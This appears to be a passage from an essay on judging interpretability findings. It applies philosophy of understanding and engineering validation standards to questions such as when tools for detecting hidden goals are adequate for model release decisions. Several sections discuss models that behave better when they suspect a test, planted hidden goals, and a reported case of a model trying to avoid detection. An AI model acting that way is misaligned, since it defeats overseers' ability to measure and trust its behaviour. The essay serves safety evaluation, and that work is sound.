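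Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) used the method to judge between explanations of small networks that had learned how rearrangements of five objects combine. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The method is a good way to expose an explanation that sounds right but leaves out too much.

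However, a compact proof measures the explanation, not people's understanding of it, since a computer could check a short proof that nobody understood. Researchers have to test people to find out whether an explanation gives them understanding.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict what a classifier would do, with and without explanations from five methods. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. One method helped people predict a model that classified tabular data, and another helped them predict how a model's output would change when the input changed. People also rated the explanations, but the ratings did not show which ones had helped. This is the gap between feeling and ability that Kuorikoski describes. The study used simple classifiers and older methods, so it doesn't show that attribution graphs would do equally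 badly.

In the more recent experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, interpretability tools didn't help an AI agent answer "what if" questions about prompts either.

Such tests should ask questions that readers can't easily answer without the explanation. Anyone can predict that a good language model will answer "Sacramento" if the prompt mentions Oakland, because that is the correct answer. If readers get 18 of 20 such predictions right before they see an explanation and 19 afterwards, the improvement is small because they had little left to learn. If they go from 6 to 15 on questions about mistakes and interventions, they have learned something from the explanation. The questions should also be new, since someone who has read about the swap with California can remember the result.

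### Verdicts on the Dallas finding

The accounts lead to different verdicts depending on who is supposed to understand. The table compares the researchers who made the finding, a reader who believes their report, and the operator who can steer the model but knows nothing about its features:

| Test | Researchers | Reader | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a correct explanation and can use it (Beisbart) | Largely | Partly | No |
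| Can foresee consequences in outline (de Regt) | For similar prompts | For similar prompts | No |
| Can answer "what if" questions (Woodward, Kuorikoski) | Some | Fewer | Only by using the software |
| Can control the result (Lenhard) | Yes | No | Yes, at least for single answers |

The researchers largely meet Beisbart's conditions. They have an explanation that leads from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the interventions give them good reasons to accept it. The explanation is incomplete because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, but Beisbart allows explanations to simplify. The reader has the same explanation and accepts it on the researchers' word. If the reader can apply it to a new case, they understand it as Barbara does. Otherwise, they only believe it, as Tom does.

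De Regt's test is harder to apply. Researchers and readers can both predict, without calculating anything, that replacing "Texas" with another state should produce that state's capital. But de Regt also requires the explanation to come from an intelligible theory, and interpretability has no agreed theory of features. Read strictly, his account implies that no one understands the answer yet. That seems too severe, since people understood a good deal about how diseases spread before they had germ theory. Still, his account does explain why success with the Dallas prompt helps so little with other kinds of prompt.

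The "what if" test is the most useful because it shows the limits of understanding. The researchers can answer "what if" questions about the features they suppressed or swapped. It is harder to predict how often the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" would be enough if the "Texas" features were only half as active, or whether the model would take the same two steps if the question came in the middle of a long conversation.

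The accounts disagree most sharply about the operator. By Lenhard's test, someone who can reliably produce "Sacramento" has at least the beginnings of understanding, and Toon might say that the operator and the software understand the model together. By Beisbart's test, the operator understands nothing about why the model answered "Austin". Beisbart's verdict seems right for a person who only presses buttons. But an operator who kept changing the prompt and recording what the software did might start to predict the results, and could then use those predictions to work out an explanation.

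## Deciding what a finding may be used for

Someone can understand an interpretability finding and have good evidence for it without knowing whether it is good enough to act on, because that depends on the action. The Dallas finding is good enough to illustrate two-step reasoning in a lecture, but not good enough to justify releasing a model.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Scientists have the same problem with models they know to be partly false. Every climate model simplifies clouds, for example, so scientists learn little by asking whether the whole model is true. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that they should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She warns that if they think they have "confirmed the model", they may go on to trust other results that it gets wrong.

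She distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if someone who uses it achieves their purpose that time. It is adequate in a *context of use* if people of a certain kind, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, would very likely achieve the purpose. How likely success must be can depend on how important the purpose is.

A model needs more than accuracy to be adequate for a purpose. Parker mentions equations that are very accurate but so complex that their users can't see what explains the result. An attribution graph with thousands of arrows could fail for the same reason. A model can also be adequate for one purpose and not another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

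People don't always know what others will use their results for. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the adequacy-for-purpose view from models to data. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that the view can work badly when one group produces the data and another uses it, as in research on microbes. Feature labels have this problem too. Someone who labels features for a public website can't know whether a reader will browse the labels out of curiosity or build a safety monitor from them. Publishing error rates with the labels would let each reader judge whether they are accurate enough for the intended use.

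### From measured accuracy to a decision

Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, divide validation into three tasks:

1. Measure the model's accuracy by comparing it with experiments.
2. Estimate its accuracy under the conditions of intended use, which may differ from those of the experiments.
3. Decide whether that accuracy meets the requirements of the use.

Engineering societies disagree about how much of this to call validation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' (ASME) guide includes all three tasks, while the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' guide includes only the measurement. Two engineers can therefore call a model "validated" and mean different things.

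Most tests of interpretability findings only measure accuracy, but how much accuracy is enough depends on what the finding will be used for. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 92% of interventions on short factual prompts, and researchers estimate that its accuracy could drop to as low as 82% in long conversations. That would be too low for a safety monitor that needs 90%, but high enough for choosing which components to study next.

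Oberkampf and Trucano add that an accurate model of a system doesn't make the system safe. Similarly, a well-supported finding might show that a language model is dangerous, so a release decision depends on both the finding and the quality of the evidence.

Engineers often can't test a complete system, such as a nuclear plant during an accident, so they test simpler cases at several levels, from single physical processes up to whole subsystems. Oberkampf and Trucano say that a result at one level supports conclusions about the levels immediately above and below it. Interpretability researchers could arrange their tests in a similar order: compiled networks, small trained networks with planted circuits, language models with planted goals, and finally commercial models whose goals nobody knows. By this rule, success on compiled networks would justify some confidence about small trained networks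 but very little about a commercial model. Even this may be too much confidence, because a compiled network is not part of a commercial model such as Claude in the way that an engineer's simpler cases are part of the complete system.

### How engineers set the evidence they need

In 2018, ASME published V&V 40, a standard for computational models of medical devices. Engineers who follow it first state the context of use, meaning what question the model will help to answer and how. They then rate two things:

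- **Influence:** how much the decision depends on the model, compared with other evidence.
- **Consequence:** how bad the outcome would be if the model were wrong.

Together, these ratings give the *model risk*, and a higher risk calls for better evidence. CMAC's *Stage 3*, guidance from a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, uses the same two ratings to decide how much verification and validation a model needs. If the model falls short, CMAC's *Stage 7* calls for more development or validation. Engineers can also restrict what they use the model for, which lowers the risk, so they need less evidence.

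ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the standard to the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee. Engineers use a simulation to identify the tray size most likely to fail, then run a physical fatigue test on that size. A mistake in the simulation could be serious even though it doesn't replace the test, because the weakest size might never be tested. An interpretability tool has a similar role when safety testers use it to decide where to look.

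NASA developed its own standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, and engineers judged that any damage was not serious. They had relied on a model based on the effects of small meteorites, although the piece of foam was large. Under the standard, teams rate a model on several factors, including verification, validation and its history of use. Separate ratings make it easier to notice when a model has a long record of success but nobody has tested it under the conditions that now matter.

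*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines model risk as the expected consequence of wrong or unhelpful outputs. If error $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, this is

$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i.$$

The paper recommends weighing this risk against the model's benefits and considering that existing practice is risky too. An interpretability tool that misses most hidden goals could still be worth using if other tests miss nearly all of them. The benefit would disappear if a company dropped some of those other tests because it had the tool.

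ESRD, which sells simulation software, objects in *Trustworthiness in simulation* that the ASME and NASA standards are about process. A team can carry out every required activity and still not know how large the error is in the quantity that matters to the decision. ESRD has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is correct and also applies to interpretability checklists.

### What the interpretability checklists leave out

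*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. They should then report how much error remains, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with null networks, and how far the claim extends. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

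*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines for outside auditors, to be revised continually on a public platform. The guidelines include running a method on networks with known mechanisms, trying several sets of prompts, and checking whether features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained.

One example of an audit uses an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions. The study identifies components that raise the probability of the answer "urgent". The auditors can reproduce this result, but some of the components hardly affect whether the model prefers "urgent" to "non-urgent".

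This can happen because a model turns its raw scores into probabilities by comparing all the possible answers. Suppose "urgent" and "non-urgent" each have a score of 1 and a third answer, "unclear", has a score of 3. The probability of "urgent" is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^1 + e^3} \approx 11\%.$$

If an intervention lowers the score for "unclear" to 0 and changes no other score, the probability of "urgent" rises to 42%, although the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent" are still equal.

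The imaginary auditors conclude that nobody should use the study for clinical decisions until the researchers repeat it with a better measure. But which measure is better depends on the use. For example, if a hospital called a doctor whenever the probability of "urgent" exceeded 30%, these components would matter a great deal.

CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, contains six tests of a circuit:

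- **Patching:** does the circuit preserve the behaviour when values outside it come from another prompt?
- **Ablation:** does it still work when researchers remove everything else?
- **Stability:** does the same method find a similar circuit in another sample of data?
- **Robustness:** does the patching result hold when the prompts change?
- **Baselines:** does the circuit do better than others of the same size, such as random ones?
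- **Generalisation:** does it also work on a related task?

Using several tests helps, because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another. On the two-name task in GPT-2, one method's circuit scored a perfect 1.00 for patching but only 0.22 for ablation. Another method's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the same tests, yet its fifteen highest-ranked components included none of the attention heads in the published circuit. None of the six tests would have revealed this disagreement, though it doesn't prove the circuit wrong. The generalisation score can also mislead. One version divides the circuit's performance on the new task by that on the original, so a circuit that recovers only 30% of the behaviour on both gets a perfect 1.

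The table compares what each list covers.

| Check | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Lan and colleagues | Seth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with known answers | No | Yes | No |
| Null networks | Yes | Yes | No, only other circuits in the same network |
| Rival explanations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes to data or prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy required for the intended use | No | No, only preset tolerances | No |
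| Detection rate for hidden mechanisms | No | No, only for individual features | No |

All three lists leave out the last two checks, which matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. Lan and colleagues come closest to including them by checking *recall*, the share of true cases in which a feature becomes active. For example, a feature for deception might stay inactive during financial fraud because a more specific feature activates instead.

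### Conditions nobody has tested

An ASME teaching module on validation gives the example of a traffic model that engineers should test with data from rush hour, not from a quiet Sunday morning. Parker calls a test *direct* when people try a model on a sample of the cases they will use it for. Often they can't do this. For example, they can't directly test a model of how radioactive material spreads after a nuclear accident without waiting for an accident. Scientists can test it *indirectly* on other materials in other places, but success over flat ground is weak evidence that the model will work for a reactor surrounded by hills.

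**Unfamiliar prompts.** A small share of unfamiliar cases can outweigh a very good test result. Suppose tests show that a tool is wrong on at most 0.1% of ordinary prompts, but 5% of the prompts in actual use are unlike any that researchers tested. If nothing is known about the tool's accuracy on those, its overall error rate could be as high as

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 5.1\%.$$

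More tests on ordinary prompts would barely lower this figure. Researchers would have to test the unfamiliar ones.

Companies often continue to train a model after researchers have studied it, so a finding about the earlier version is only indirect evidence about the later one. Training may have removed the mechanism, or moved it to a different direction in activation space, where an old probe would no longer detect it. Lan and colleagues want auditors to record the exact version they examined. Researchers could also keep a set of interventions with known results, such as the California swap, and repeat them on each new version. If the results changed, they would know to retrain their tools.

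If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results are especially hard to extrapolate to ordinary use, because the test changes the behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in 4% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 75% of test runs but only 1% of ordinary runs, testers will see harm in 1% of runs and users in nearly 4%. Repeating the same test would make testers more confident in the 1% figure without bringing it closer to the rate users see.

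Interpretability could help here by identifying the runs in which the model suspected it was being tested. But a tool calibrated on prompts that openly mention a test also has to extrapolate to suspicions the model formed on its own, and it may miss them.

### When a search finds nothing

The invented search for a deception mechanism assumed a 10% chance beforehand and no false alarms. On the same assumptions, a search for a hidden goal that has detection rate $d$ and finds nothing leaves a chance of

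$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d) + 0.9}.$$

| Detection rate | Remaining chance of a hidden goal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If nobody has measured the detection rate, "we found no sign of a hidden goal" is compatible with every row of the table. The statement may be true and still give a reader almost no reason to change their mind about whether the model has a hidden goal.

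Showing that a tool has a high detection rate takes many test cases. If the tool finds the planted goal in every one of $n$ models, researchers can be 95% confident that its detection rate is above 90% only if $0.9^n \leq 0.05$, which requires at least 29 models. Showing that the rate is above 99% requires at least 299. These figures hold only if the planted goals are a fair sample of the goals that matter.

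Testing a tool repeatedly on one model can't replace testing it on a variety of models. With the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's auditing agents identified one model's planted goal in up to 15% of attempts. At the 15% rate, ten independent attempts would find that goal at least once about 80% of the time. But all ten might miss a goal planted in a different way, so we can infer little from the 15% rate about what share of hidden goals the tool can find.

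A useful report of a negative finding would specify which model version, layers and prompts the researchers searched, and how well the same procedure worked on known cases. "We found no hidden goal, using a procedure that found 27 of 30 planted ones" is much more informative than "we found no hidden goal". With the first statement, readers could estimate that the detection rate is probably between 73% and 98%, and then ask how the goals were planted.

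### Findings in pre-release assessments

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. They relied on the tool much more in some cases than in others.

In V&V 40's terms, the tool had little influence on the conclusion about Opus 4.6's Russian replies, because researchers could check the training data directly. It had much more influence on the claim that Mythos Preview was trying to avoid detection, because researchers couldn't confirm the motive from the transcript.

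The researchers published important qualifications, including that their agents had a low success rate and that the descriptions often contain false claims. These are good reasons to use a description as a lead. But the qualifications don't include an error rate for claims about motives, which someone would need before relying on the description of Mythos Preview in a release decision.

Interpretability tools can be valuable even as an unreliable source of leads, provided people check the leads, because behavioural tests have a known weakness when a model may be hiding something. But it's still fair to question whether the tools add anything, since they didn't help the agent that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. A company could also become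 falsely confident if it searched for problems and found none.

### Is usefulness the right standard?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for judging interpretability by its usefulness on practical tasks. This fits well with Parker's view. If engineers want to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, they can measure whether an intervention works without first settling whether the features it acts on are the model's true units. A practical test can also expose an explanation that sounds convincing but has no practical use.

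Lan and colleagues reply that people still have to define success. Someone who says an intervention "works" may have tested it only on a benchmark that doesn't resemble actual use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark needs comparisons with null networks and estimates of uncertainty. Both replies improve the practical standard more than they undermine it.

Usefulness is harder to apply as a standard to rare disasters, because nobody can measure how often a tool prevents something that has never happened. Researchers have to test the tool on a *proxy task*, such as finding goals planted in a model, and a success rate on that task isn't enough by itself to show that the tool would prevent a real disaster. Usefulness seems the right standard wherever people can observe the outcome they care about, but it can't settle the cases where interpretability is most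 needed.

### One finding, two uses

In Anthropic's test of destructive actions while coding, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned an evaluation in 16% of transcripts and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Whether this finding is good enough depends on its intended use.

One use of the finding is to suggest the hypothesis that the model behaves better in this test because it suspects that it is being tested. The finding is adequate for this use because the comparison with ordinary conversations makes it unlikely that all the mentions are false alarms, and researchers can check the hypothesis by making the test more realistic and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the hypothesis is wrong, they lose some time. Even if only one such hypothesis in six were correct, checking them all would be worthwhile as long as finding a real problem was worth more than six times the effort of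 checking one hypothesis.

Someone might also use the finding to support release, arguing that 84% of the transcripts showed no suspicion, so if the model behaved well in those, it will behave well in ordinary use. This argument treats the tool's failure to detect suspicion as evidence that there was none, so it requires knowing how often the tool detects suspicion when it is present. Ignoring false alarms, if the tool detects half of all suspicious runs, the model was suspicious in 32% of runs. If the tool detects only a fifth, the model was suspicious in 80% of runs, including about three quarters of those the tool didn't flag.

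| | Suggesting a hypothesis | Supporting release |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the finding | Low, because an experiment follows | High, if little else rules out suspicion |
| Consequence of an error | Wasted time | Release of a harmful model |
| Evidence needed | More mentions than in ordinary conversations | A measured detection rate, tests on the final version and realistic prompts, and a limit on harmful behaviour set in advance |
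| Grade | Adequate | Not adequate on this evidence |

Researchers could get a first estimate of the detection rate from runs in which the model eventually writes that it suspects a test, by checking how often the tool detected the suspicion beforehand. The estimate would probably be too high, because suspicions the model never writes down may be harder to detect.

The company could also make the release decision depend less on the tool. If the model behaved equally well in tests that closely resembled ordinary use, the case for release would rest mainly on its behaviour, and the interpretability finding wouldn't need to be nearly as strong.
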